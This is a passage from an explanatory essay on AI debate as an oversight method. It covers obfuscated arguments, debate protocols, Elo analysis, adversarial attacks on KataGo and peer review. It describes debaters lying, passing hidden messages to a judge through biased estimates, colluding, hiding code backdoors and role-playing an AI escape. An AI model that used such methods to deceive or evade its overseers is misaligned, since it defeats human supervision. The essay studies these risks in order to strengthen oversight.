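Alice now has to claim that 15 is prime, and the judge finds that it is 3 × 5. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but she couldn't have avoided it, because two true counts can't add up to a false total. Each round halves the disputed range, so a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, about 10³⁰, takes 100 rounds. The same procedure works for a long simulation if every step has a definite outcome. Alice states the simulation's state at the midpoint, and Bob says which half contains the error.

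The judge may not have to read the whole debate. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), any question that debate can settle in this model can be settled by a debate in which the number of bits the judge inspects grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Doubling the question's length then adds only a fixed number of bits.

Bob has a much harder job than the judge. To know which half contains the false total, he needs the true total for each half, and the best method known takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps for a number with *n* binary digits. The theorem avoids this difficulty by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. It also assumes that they play perfectly and that the judge applies the algorithm without error. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They infer from it that a weak judge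 need not limit debate if strong enough debaters exist and can be trained.

Even if a winning strategy exists, training may not find it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters who don't know in advance what will convince the judge. The debaters receive one question after another and are never told the right answers, so they learn only from the verdicts. In some cases, two opposing debaters never learn to answer correctly, while two cooperating debaters learn to do so after a fixed number of mistakes.

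Lechner and colleagues also find that wrong verdicts do more damage in debate than wrong labels do in ordinary learning. When a learner is shown an answer after each guess and *k* of those answers are wrong, its total number of mistakes need not be much more than *k* in the long run. In debate, on some problems, the best learner makes *d* mistakes with a perfect judge but a number proportional to *d* × *k* if the judge errs *k* times, so a small rate of bad verdicts can produce a much larger rate of bad answers.

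### A stone stays where the player puts it

The prime-counting debate works only because Alice can't take back her totals. If she could say in the last round that she had meant the extra prime to be between 1 and 8, Bob would have to start again. In Go, a stone likewise stays on its point unless the opponent captures it, and its owner can't say later that it was meant for a different one.

In Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, requiring the liar to commit to one false digit in advance raised the honest debater's win rate in the six-pixel games from 74.4% to 88.9%.

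A committed liar needs one false digit that holds up whatever the honest debater reveals, while an uncommitted liar only needs some false digit to look best at the end. If the honest debater's pixels make a 9 implausible, for instance, the uncommitted liar can work towards a 7. The honest debater therefore has to be ready for a different lie on every branch of the tree.

Committed liars did worse even though a bad choice of lie couldn't count against them. For each picture, the experimenters played a separate game for each of the nine false digits and counted the picture as a win for the liar if the liar won any of those games. Commitment also reduced the advantage of moving second. In the four-pixel games, moving second rather than first raised the honest debater's win rate by 17 percentage points against an uncommitted liar, but by only 3 points against a committed one.

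A search program, not a trained debater, chose each pixel after simulating 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge, so the results describe nearly perfect play. Good arguments don't fully explain why the judge did so much better than it did with random pixels, when it was right 59.4% of the time, because once the liar had committed to a digit, the judge had to choose between only two digits instead of ten.

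People who argue in words have more ways to avoid commitment. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates that their team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. The questions were short, confusing physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one.

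When the debaters could write whatever they liked, the dishonest one could often evade questions. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the iceberg's density varied. The dishonest debater understood the question but pretended not to, and asked one in return. Judges struggled to keep track of which questions were unanswered. Debates often turned into two people repeating their best points. They remained unreliable even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

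The team then tried something closer to the prime-counting game. Each debater divided an argument into a few short claims, and the next round dealt with only one of them. This revealed a different kind of evasion, in which a debater used an ambiguous term and chose whichever meaning suited the part under attack. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "its displacement increases, so the water spills over". If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but none occurs.

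Judges couldn't just punish vagueness, because an honest debater with 250 characters to explain an unfamiliar idea is vague too. Barnes and colleagues proposed cross-examination instead. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, which has no information about which part of the argument has since been attacked. If the copy says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the inference that the water spills over. If it says that the air is included, the honest debater points out that the air escapes rather than sinking. If it gives different answers at different times, the honest debater shows the judge both.

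In the theoretical model, cross-examination extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which contains PSPACE. The procedure requires a copy of the debater, which is easy to make for a language model. People can only approximate this, for example by having a partner who left the room earlier answer the question. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples but thought a sufficiently evasive and inconsistent liar might get around it.

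### When neither debater can find the flaw

A debater who can't change position may still win with a false argument if the opponent can't find the flaw. The argument is still false even if neither debater can refute it, unlike a move in Go, which works if neither player can refute it.

An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can locate, although both may know that it has one. In the standard example, due to Elizabeth Barnes, Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob knows that she is wrong because the Miller–Rabin test quickly tells prime numbers from composite ones without finding their factors.

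Alice supports her claim by dividing all the smaller candidates into ten intervals and saying that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these statements must be false, but to know which, Bob would have to find a factor. Nobody knows a fast way to do that, and RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring. Bob has to guess, and he probably picks an interval without a factor. Alice divides that interval into ten again, and they continue until the judge checks a single candidate and finds that it doesn't divide the number. Alice wins, although the question was easy for both debaters.

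Alice could produce the argument with little effort and without knowing where the flaw was, while Bob needed an enormous amount of work to refute it. This is the reverse of the refutation claim. The rules only let Bob choose which of Alice's statements to challenge. If he could present a case of his own, he could show the judge the result of the Miller–Rabin test. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note that obfuscation also arose naturally in Barnes's experiments, and think that debaters in some settings are likely to come to use it.

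### Writing out the whole argument

The first theoretical reply was doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2024. In its simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step against the few earlier lines it depends on. Alice has to work out every claim, so she can't hide a flaw in one she hasn't worked out. Bob can find any mistake by going through the steps himself.

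For a problem that takes *T* steps to solve, the honest debater's work is proportional to *T* log *T*, and the liar can have unlimited computing power and still lose. But a complete argument that people could check is a lot to require. For a large piece of software, it would mean documenting how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance.

A second version allows for questions on which people disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and estimates that three people in four would say its method is clearly flawed. If Bob disputes her estimate, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who say the method is clearly flawed is close enough to three quarters.

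Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long argument, so the proof requires a limit on their effect. If each judgement's probability changes by no more than some small amount, the probability of the final answer must change by no more than *K* times that amount. The average of many people's answers easily meets this condition, but a test of whether an odd number of people said yes fails it, because one wrong answer reverses the result.

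The number of human judgements is fixed for a given *K*, but it may still be very large. With *K* = 1, the paper's formula requires about 20 million judgements to settle one disputed step, and doubling *K* quadruples that number. The proof only requires the number to stay fixed, so a practical version might need far fewer.

### Putting probabilities on the parts

The 2025 paper proposes prover-estimator debate, which avoids writing out the whole argument. Alice still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now estimates how likely each one is to be true instead of having to say which is false. Alice then challenges one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. A person judges only the claim the debate reaches at the end.

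Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice gains only if she correctly says whether one of Bob's estimates is too high or too low, and her gain is proportional to the size of the error. Under this rule, not knowing where the flaw is hurts Alice instead of Bob, because she will probably choose a true claim, for which 90% is only 10 percentage points too low. If she hides another flaw in the same way in the next round, Bob's estimate will be off by about 1 percentage point.

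An honest Alice can still win if she can answer every smaller claim that comes up and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. To reverse the majority, someone would have to overturn a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of those in favour. The argument is therefore stable with ρ = 4. An argument that needs every one of 1,000 lemmas has ρ = 1,000, because one false lemma invalidates it. This is a problem for debate about mathematics, where a conclusion often depends on every step.

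If both conditions hold for nearly all questions, Alice answers nearly all of them correctly at equilibrium. If her argument is unstable, she may lose even when it is true, because Bob can give low probabilities to many of its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these losses because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Bob doesn't need stability to win on average against a dishonest Alice.

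Bob's extra work is moderate only if Alice divides her claims into a few parts at a time. The bound on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts, which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The bound on what a dishonest Alice can gain is also an average over many questions, and the strategy that achieves it depends on how Alice plays. The theorem needed repair because the original preprint defined stability incorrectly. Three of its authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

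### Checking a part at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), which shares four authors with the corrected version, replaces Bob's estimates with a random check. Alice divides her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion depends too delicately on them, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one at random, with those that matter more being likelier picks, and the debate continues with that one.

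Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim and that a majority is enough to establish it. If the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 don't support it, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of picking one of them. If she says that only 50 papers support it, a single bad one could reverse the majority and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so the rules don't let her win with such a fragile argument.

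Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the papers; he doesn't have to know which ones are bad. In the original PSPACE debate, he had to identify the flawed part himself.

The chance of catching a lie in one debate is at least 1/ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of times Alice divides a claim and ρ is the sensitivity limit. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, this is 1 in 64. About 300 debates would then catch a false answer with 99% probability, whereas checking every paper at every level would take almost a million checks.

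Li and colleagues assume that Alice can find a division that isn't too sensitive and can answer all its parts, that everyone agrees on how the parts combine, and that the human verdict at the end is correct. Under these assumptions, an honest Alice with a true claim always wins. If they repeat the debate often enough, Bob can catch any false claim, however Alice plays. Honesty is therefore the best strategy on each question separately, rather than on average, and neither debater has to adapt to the other.

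Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts. Finding a flawed part reliably takes a number of verdicts proportional to ρ^*d*. If a protocol consults fewer, somebody could reverse the conclusion by changing a set of answers that the protocol would probably never check. With ρ = 4, three rounds and a 10% chance of error, the minimum is 52.

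The lower bound counts everything that the honest debater and the judge together consult, including the debater's own predictions of what a person would say. It is therefore consistent with the fixed number of judgements in doubly-efficient debate, which saves human time by leaving most of this work to the debater.

The lower bound also explains why Alice's prime-number argument is so hard to defeat. She claims that none of ten intervals contains a factor, so ρ is 10, and after *d* rounds Bob needs on the order of 10^*d* checks, which means checking every candidate. Random checking helps when the evidence for a claim is spread widely enough that no small set of errors could overturn it. Going further would require knowing something about human judgement besides its verdicts. Li and colleagues doubt that the usual mathematical methods would work, because they amount to reading the judge's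 code.

### Choosing among winning arguments

All three replies are meant to produce a correct verdict. A player in a strong position often has several winning moves, and a debater with a true claim often has several winning arguments. It hardly matters which winning move a Go player picks, but a judge reads the debater's argument and may come to believe other things besides the verdict.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe. The debater can do this honestly while choosing evidence that subtly suggests maintenance was neglected, which nobody asked the judge to decide. The judge reaches the correct verdict, but the debater has still used the debate for its own purpose.

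Holland and colleagues work this out for the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice estimates a probability at each step. She could shift every estimate slightly up if a hidden hypothesis is true and slightly down if it is false. If the shift is small enough, her chance of winning barely changes, because no single estimate is wrong enough for Bob to challenge successfully. The information reaching the judge grows in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until there is nothing more to reveal.

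The channel is narrow in this protocol. With *K* = 1, the theorem covers shifts below 1/2400, about 0.04 of a percentage point, and for shifts of that size it guarantees a substantial leak only after several million steps. Holland and colleagues ran no experiments with language models. Still, honest debaters in this formal model can pass on a hidden message without losing, and the guarantees about correct verdicts do not rule that out.

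They also propose a partial remedy that lets Bob challenge Alice's average error over the last *W* steps as well as any single estimate. If the steps are independent, chance errors tend to cancel out while a deliberate shift doesn't, so a longer window catches a smaller shift. Alice wins a true claim at least 60% of the time if she reports honestly, but less than 1% of the time if her shift is large enough for the window to detect. The judge has to do more work, and smaller shifts remain possible. The remedy also needs a number to average at every step, and a debater who selects true facts about a bridge doesn't provide one.

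## What a win says about the winner

Elo ratings, which were first developed for chess, show how safely an amateur can assume that the winner of a single professional Go game is the better player.

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, fitted so that rating differences predict results. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If a player's rating is *d* points above the opponent's, the formula is:

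expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Only the difference between two players' ratings matters, so adding 100 points to everyone's rating changes no prediction. The scale is logarithmic. In the version that *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) uses, a rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of a player's strength. A player 400 points ahead is therefore ten times as strong and wins ten games for each one lost.

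For a gap of 200 points, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. If there are no draws and the amateur has no idea beforehand which professional is stronger, the winner of a single game has a 76% chance of being the stronger player. The table shows how this chance changes with the gap and the number of games.

| Rating gap | Stronger player wins one game | Stronger player wins most of nine |
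|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57% | 67% |
| 200 | 76% | 96% |
| 400 | 91% | 99.9% |

An amateur can learn very little about which of two professionals is stronger from a single game if they are nearly equal, but can be nearly certain after nine games if they are less evenly matched.

### The stronger player and the better position

The judge of a debate is looking for the right answer, which is more like a winning position than a strong player. A strong player sometimes beats a weaker one from a bad position.

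In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human Go player, played three games against KataGo, the strongest Go program, with a two-stone handicap in his favour. He lost the first game and won the next two. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he started the deciding game with an estimated 99% chance of winning, equivalent to a lead of 18.5 points. IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that his estimated chance in the first game had briefly passed 99% before he made a serious mistake in one corner. Before the match, he called it impossible to beat AI on even terms. Afterwards, he said he still couldn't be sure of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

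A program's estimate of a player's chance of winning usually describes what would happen if the program played both sides, so a player given a 99% chance could still lose one game in three to a stronger opponent. KataGo's network, for example, learns to predict the results of KataGo's games against itself, as *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) explains. Between equal players, a 99% chance corresponds to an advantage worth about 800 Elo points. The stones gave Shin something like that advantage, and KataGo's greater skill offset some of it. Three games are far too few to measure how much.

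Spectators of that match knew about the two stones and could allow for them. The judge of a debate doesn't know who has the better position, because the debate is supposed to reveal it, so any difference in the debaters' skill adds noise to the result.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that arguing for the truth is worth 200 rating points, so an honest debater beats an equally skilled liar 76% of the time. If the liar is 300 points stronger, the honest debater is 100 points behind overall and wins only about 36% of debates. Holding more debates makes this worse. The right answer wins a majority of nine debates only about 19% of the time, because repetition averages out luck but not the difference in skill. More games help the Go amateur because the amateur wants to measure skill.

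The experiment with handwritten digits gives an idea of what truth might be worth in a real contest. The same search program played both sides, and the win rates that Irving and colleagues report are easy to convert to rating differences. In the six-pixel games where the liar didn't have to commit to a digit, the honest debater won 67.4% of games when moving first and 81.5% when moving second, equivalent to rating leads of about 126 and 258 points. Truth was therefore worth about 190 points, and moving second about 65. When the liar had to commit, truth was worth about 360 points and moving second about 27.

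If the false answer to a question is easier to argue for, arguing for the true one would be a disadvantage, and an honest debater would need more skill than the liar to be favored to win.

### Matching the debaters

The 2018 proposal addresses unequal skill by making both debaters copies of one model, which removes the liar's 300-point advantage in the illustration. The copies still differ in who speaks first. Irving and colleagues point out that the advantage from speaking order can be measured from the results, and they suggest three ways to remove it.

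The debaters could make their statements simultaneously, though the resulting game might be harder to learn. They could also debate the question twice, with the order reversed, and the judge could decide who did better overall, but this doubles the judge's reading. A third option is komi, the points that the second player receives in Go as compensation, which the paper gives as 6.5. Komi in debate would require the judge to score the margin of victory, and Irving and colleagues aren't sure how to ask for such a score. They add that ordinary verdicts might be enough if they are noisy, because a slightly better performance then makes a win slightly more likely instead of changing nothing.

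Komi works because everybody can see who moved first, so the results of many games show how large the advantage is. Nobody can work out a similar correction for skill at lying from ordinary debates, because that would require knowing which side was right in each one.

If the debaters are unequal, having them swap answers helps more than having them swap turns. In the illustration, the stronger debater wins 95% of debates when arguing for the truth, and the weaker one wins 36%. Suppose they debate the question twice, swapping answers in between, and the judge accepts an answer only if it wins both times. The true answer wins both debates about 34% of the time, and the false one about 3%. The odds are therefore about ten to one in favour of the truth, exactly what two equally skilled debaters would have produced.

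However, the other 63% of pairs end with one win for each answer, and the judge learns nothing from them. The calculation assumes that the two verdicts are independent, but the same judge may make the same mistake twice. Someone also has to assign the answers, which Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid because it means explicitly training systems to deceive.

They also suggest letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. They think this would make a deliberate lie trivial to discover, but the opponent would still have to convince the judge that it was false.

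### Gambling from behind

A Go player who is losing may start a large fight. On average this makes the final margin worse, but it increases the chance of winning, and a loss by 30 points counts the same as a loss by 3. Irving and colleagues expect debaters to behave similarly if the judge only names a winner. The losing debater might search for a subtle argument with a small chance of being decisive, which would be useful, or might lie.

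Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Bob is losing and the judge could score his performance from −1 to 1. If he argues honestly, he has a 10% chance of winning with a score of 0.1 and otherwise loses with −0.4. If he tells a bold lie, he has a 25% chance of winning with 0.2, but the judge gives him −1 if Alice exposes it. If only winning counts, Bob should lie, because lying raises his chance of winning from 10% to 25%.

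Irving and colleagues propose rewarding the debaters with the scores themselves, so that Alice receives a number from −1 to 1 and Bob receives its negative. Bob then averages −0.35 if he is honest and −0.70 if he lies, so he does better to lose honestly. This result depends on the judge punishing exposed lies harshly. If Bob received −0.4 for an exposed lie, the same as for an honest defeat, lying would average −0.25 and he should lie.

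KataGo doesn't seem to gamble much. Shin told reporters that AI's weakness was being "too perfect", and that it took no desperate risks even when behind. Self-play may explain this, because a gamble usually works only if the opponent makes a mistake, and a program that has practised against itself has learned to predict good replies. A debater trained by self-play might likewise predict that its copy will expose a lie. But a lie in debate can also succeed because the judge doesn't follow the refutation, and the judge doesn't improve as the debaters do.

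### Rating the judge against the debaters

Elo ratings can also describe the contest between a judge and the debaters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies four games between a supervisor, called the Guard, and a model that tries to defeat supervision, called the Houdini. In the debate game, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are the Houdini.

The other three games are:

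- Mafia, a party game in which five villagers try to identify one secret killer
- a game in which one model hides a backdoor in a program and another inspects the code
- a role-played attempt by an AI system to escape from its company

Engels and colleagues gave each model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, fitted to the results of all the pairings. They compared these with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which chatbot gave the better answer. They treated the Arena rating as a rough measure of general ability.

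"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" proposes that skill at each game depends on general ability in three stages. Small improvements don't help a model that is too weak to play. Past that point, its results rise steadily with ability until further ability stops helping. The paper tests this with a counting game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who leaves the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always win. Once models had found this strategy, stronger ones did no better.

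The debates lasted three rounds and covered 20 questions from each of four collections. When a question was about an article, the judge couldn't see the article. On three of the collections, more capable models were better judges, while debaters' ratings hardly changed with ability. On the fourth, which had yes-or-no questions, neither rating changed much with ability. Engels and colleagues find the results promising because they suggest that a good judge could stay effective against extremely persuasive debaters.

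A flat line for the debaters shows less than it seems to. Engels and colleagues rate the two debaters together, so a more persuasive liar also faces a more persuasive honest opponent, and they say they expected a flat line from an adversarial game. Their ratings measure the judge against the pair of debaters, so they don't show how many points a debater gains by arguing for the truth, or what happens when the liar is the stronger debater.

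Engels and colleagues also used the fitted lines to estimate how well a weak supervisor could oversee a model 400 general points stronger. The supervisor could work through models of intermediate strength, each supervising the next, and every step had to succeed. The estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the backdoor game and 9.4% for the escape game. The debate figure is hard to compare with the others because a judge who tosses a coin is right in half of all debates, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

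The other games provide evidence about whether lying is harder than catching lies. In Mafia, greater ability helped the villagers more than it helped the killer, which fits the refutation claim. In the backdoor game, it helped the attackers more, but this was because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape the inspector than those of weaker models.

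All these models were instructed to deceive, and none had been trained to do it better. Engels and colleagues also warn that two debaters might cooperate to mislead the judge, and that a model might argue better for some positions than others regardless of which are true. Using identical copies wouldn't remove the second problem, since both would share the bias. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trends continue for today's much stronger models.

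### How to beat KataGo by playing badly

The results of an attack on KataGo show that wins can be a misleading sign of skill even over a thousand games. Inferring skill from winning therefore takes more than a large number of games, the only requirement considered so far.

Wang and colleagues trained programs, which they call adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary played against copies of KataGo that did not learn from the games. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It started by playing at random against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

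The first adversary took advantage of the scoring rule. Under the rules that KataGo trained with, players don't agree to remove hopeless stones at the end, so a stone stays on the board unless the opponent captures it. On the five-by-five board described earlier, Black would draw 11 to 11 by passing too soon, instead of winning 15 to 10. The adversary left stones in territory that KataGo effectively controlled. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the count favoured the adversary. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, which means choosing moves without looking ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

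Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. So they trained another, which led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of such a game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%. It often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

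This attack also worked when KataGo looked ahead. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, where Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, when a single move could take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists positions in which KataGo missed the correct move even with a billion visits.

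Yet human amateurs beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can describe this cycle. A 97.3% win rate would put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo, and the amateurs who beat it would have to rank higher still. A spectator who knew only that the adversary had beaten KataGo in about 970 of 1,000 games would wrongly conclude that it was the best Go player in the world, even though the scoring rule had named the right winner every time.

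People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone, so exploiting a known blind spot outweighed a huge advantage in position.

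The adversary did much worse against programs it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Even these win rates are remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs. Other people have since used the ring attack by hand against several strong programs.

### What self-play leaves out

This crude trick worked even though KataGo had trained by finding and correcting its own weaknesses. Self-play may not remove such weaknesses, because it only rewards a program for beating its current self. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that always plays rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the previous one, but none is harder to beat than the others.

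Exploitability measures how far a strategy is from equilibrium by how much the best possible opponent could gain beyond a fair result. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock loses every game to an opponent who always chooses paper. Choosing at random, with equal probability for each option, ensures that a player doesn't lose on average to anyone.

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) says that in games with hidden information, the simplest forms of self-play generally cycle, diverge or become chaotic instead of settling at an equilibrium. In an older method called fictitious play, each new version learns to beat the average of all earlier versions instead of only the latest. If the earlier versions have played rock three times and paper once, for example, the best reply is paper, which beats rock three times and draws once. As this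 continues, the average of all the versions is guaranteed to become impossible to exploit. In a game as large as Go, however, nobody can calculate the best reply exactly.

Neither Go nor debate has to involve hidden information. But Irving and colleagues note that players with limited computing power in some ways resemble players who can't see everything, because they can't work out all that follows from what they see. Other researchers had argued that games like Go have fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles as players improve. The ring attack is a clear exception at a level far above any human.

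Irving and colleagues feared honest debaters would forget how to answer lies. KataGo's problem was slightly different, since there is no sign that it ever learned to protect a ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suspect it had too little incentive to do so. An opponent that is equally strong and reasons the same way may never try the attack.

Having two copies of one model debate each other is only a partial remedy. It prevents the liar from being the stronger debater, but the copies have the same blind spots. If neither has learned to recognise a certain kind of bad argument, neither will practise refuting it, and both may look excellent until they face a different opponent.

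Irving and colleagues accept that real debaters will only get close to perfect play. They hope that these debaters would still try to be honest and would merely miss some arguments, but they call this hope "far from a solid argument". In ordinary games, KataGo is much closer to perfect play than any human, yet it still made mistakes that a human would avoid.

### Training against the exploits

Developers can train a program against each exploit as they find it. KataGo's developer, David Wu, began doing this in December 2022. He started 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. KataGo still played mostly against itself, and the original adversary did steadily worse against it. The adversary won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023 that used 32 visits per move.

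Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program. The adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring. This extra training was less efficient than the original attack, and they thought far more defensive training might eventually make exploiting KataGo take too much compute.

Tseng and colleagues tested that hope with three defences, and new attackers beat all of them. The first was longer practice against the ring, which newer versions of KataGo had already had. The second was nine rounds of training in which a defender learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new defender. The third was a Go program they built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's design was to blame.

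| Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by FAR.AI, the research institute that employed several of the team. The May 2024 network did worse than its predecessor at 65,536 visits, even though Wu had added positions from the newest attacks to its training. But it faced a different attacker, which used a larger ring.

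In one attack that didn't involve rings, KataGo gave away two stones, apparently to capture one back, but the rule against repeating a position made the recapture illegal. KataGo had trained with that rule, and its network's input marked the moves that the rule forbids. The attacker used 6% as much computation as KataGo's training and won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays far beyond human strength.

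Defenders in the nine-round experiment showed little sign of forgetting, since each usually beat all the earlier attackers as well as the latest one. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which still included games from every previous round. So debaters who keep practising against old lies may well remember how to answer them, much as Irving and colleagues hoped when they suggested training against a pool of past opponents. They noted that the first AlphaGo had used such a pool and that its successors had managed without one.

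The defender was weakest against new attacks. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker, which had never played any of the intermediate defenders. It won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the computation used for that defender. Its attack was another ring. Human players can hardly tell these rings apart and answer them all easily, but each variation was largely a new problem for the program.

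The defence held the fresh attacker to wins in only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and more training didn't help the attacker. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them during the nine rounds, so patching a known weakness takes relatively little computation. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, and that faster ways of finding attacks would help most. But they judge that the attacker has the advantage for now, even in a game with simple rules and superhuman players.

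Both teams also recommended training against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test of this idea in the fighting game Street Fighter. Programs trained with two population methods were generally harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent. But a new program trained specifically to beat them won more than half its games against every one, so none was close to an equilibrium. More encouragingly, *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that language models trained against an improving attacker became steadily better at resisting attacks kept out of their training.

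Researchers could adapt the Go experiments into a stricter test of debate than counting wins in self-play. They would freeze a trained honest debater, train a new liar against it, and record how much computation the liar needs before it starts to win. A low figure would be evidence against the refutation claim, even if the honest debater had beaten every earlier opponent. The model that predicts human verdicts needs the same test. While it stays fixed, both debaters can search it for blind spots, just as the adversary searched the frozen copy of KataGo.

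## How well referees find errors in papers

The roles in peer review roughly match those in a debate. An author submits a paper that proposes an answer to some question. A few referees, usually scientists who work on similar problems, look for faults in it. The author can often reply, and an editor then decides whether to publish. The editor has usually thought about the question less than the author or the referees, so the editor's position is much like that of a debate judge.

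NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, works this way on a large scale. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the conference received 9,122 papers in 2021 and had more than 8,000 referees. Authors received at least three reviews for nearly every paper and had a week to respond. The referees then discussed the paper, and an area chair, who does an editor's job at a conference, recommended a decision. There were 708 area chairs, so each handled about 13 papers.

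The comparison with debate is weakest on incentives. Bob wins a debate by exposing Alice, but a referee gains almost nothing by finding a flaw. NeurIPS doesn't pay its referees. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* lists altruism, a supervisor's request and a wish to keep up with the field as reasons for reviewing, and says most referees do it without training or reward.

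Referees also usually assume good faith. They don't repeat the experiments they read about, so they must take most of the data on trust. An author who invents a result knows something that no referee can learn from the paper. In a debate between two copies of one model, Bob at least starts out knowing whatever Alice knows.

Referees also help decide the verdict, by scoring the paper and recommending a decision, whereas in a debate Bob has no vote on whether he beat Alice. They consider originality, clarity and importance as well, so they may recommend rejecting a paper in which every statement is true. And they may not have checked the details. NeurIPS referees in 2021 rated their own confidence from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or below was defined on the form to mean that they hadn't carefully checked the mathematics and other details.

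### Twelve hours against a thousand

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike treats peer review as evidence that evaluation is easy. He estimates that a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write. Four referees who spend three hours each review it in 12 hours, roughly an eightieth of the time. Yet when two committees review the same papers separately, they agree on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. He puts their agreement on which papers deserve a talk or a "spotlight" at 94%. He calls this incredibly high, and points out that the people who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with each other only 70–80% of the time.

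Leike thinks the same holds for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. If so, AI systems could do most of the research and people could check it. He says it would count as evidence against his view if referees agreed no more often than chance.

His figures come from an experiment that Beygelzimer and colleagues ran while in charge of the 2021 conference. They picked 10% of the submissions at random and gave each paper to two committees that didn't know about each other. 882 of these papers were still under review when the first reviews went out.

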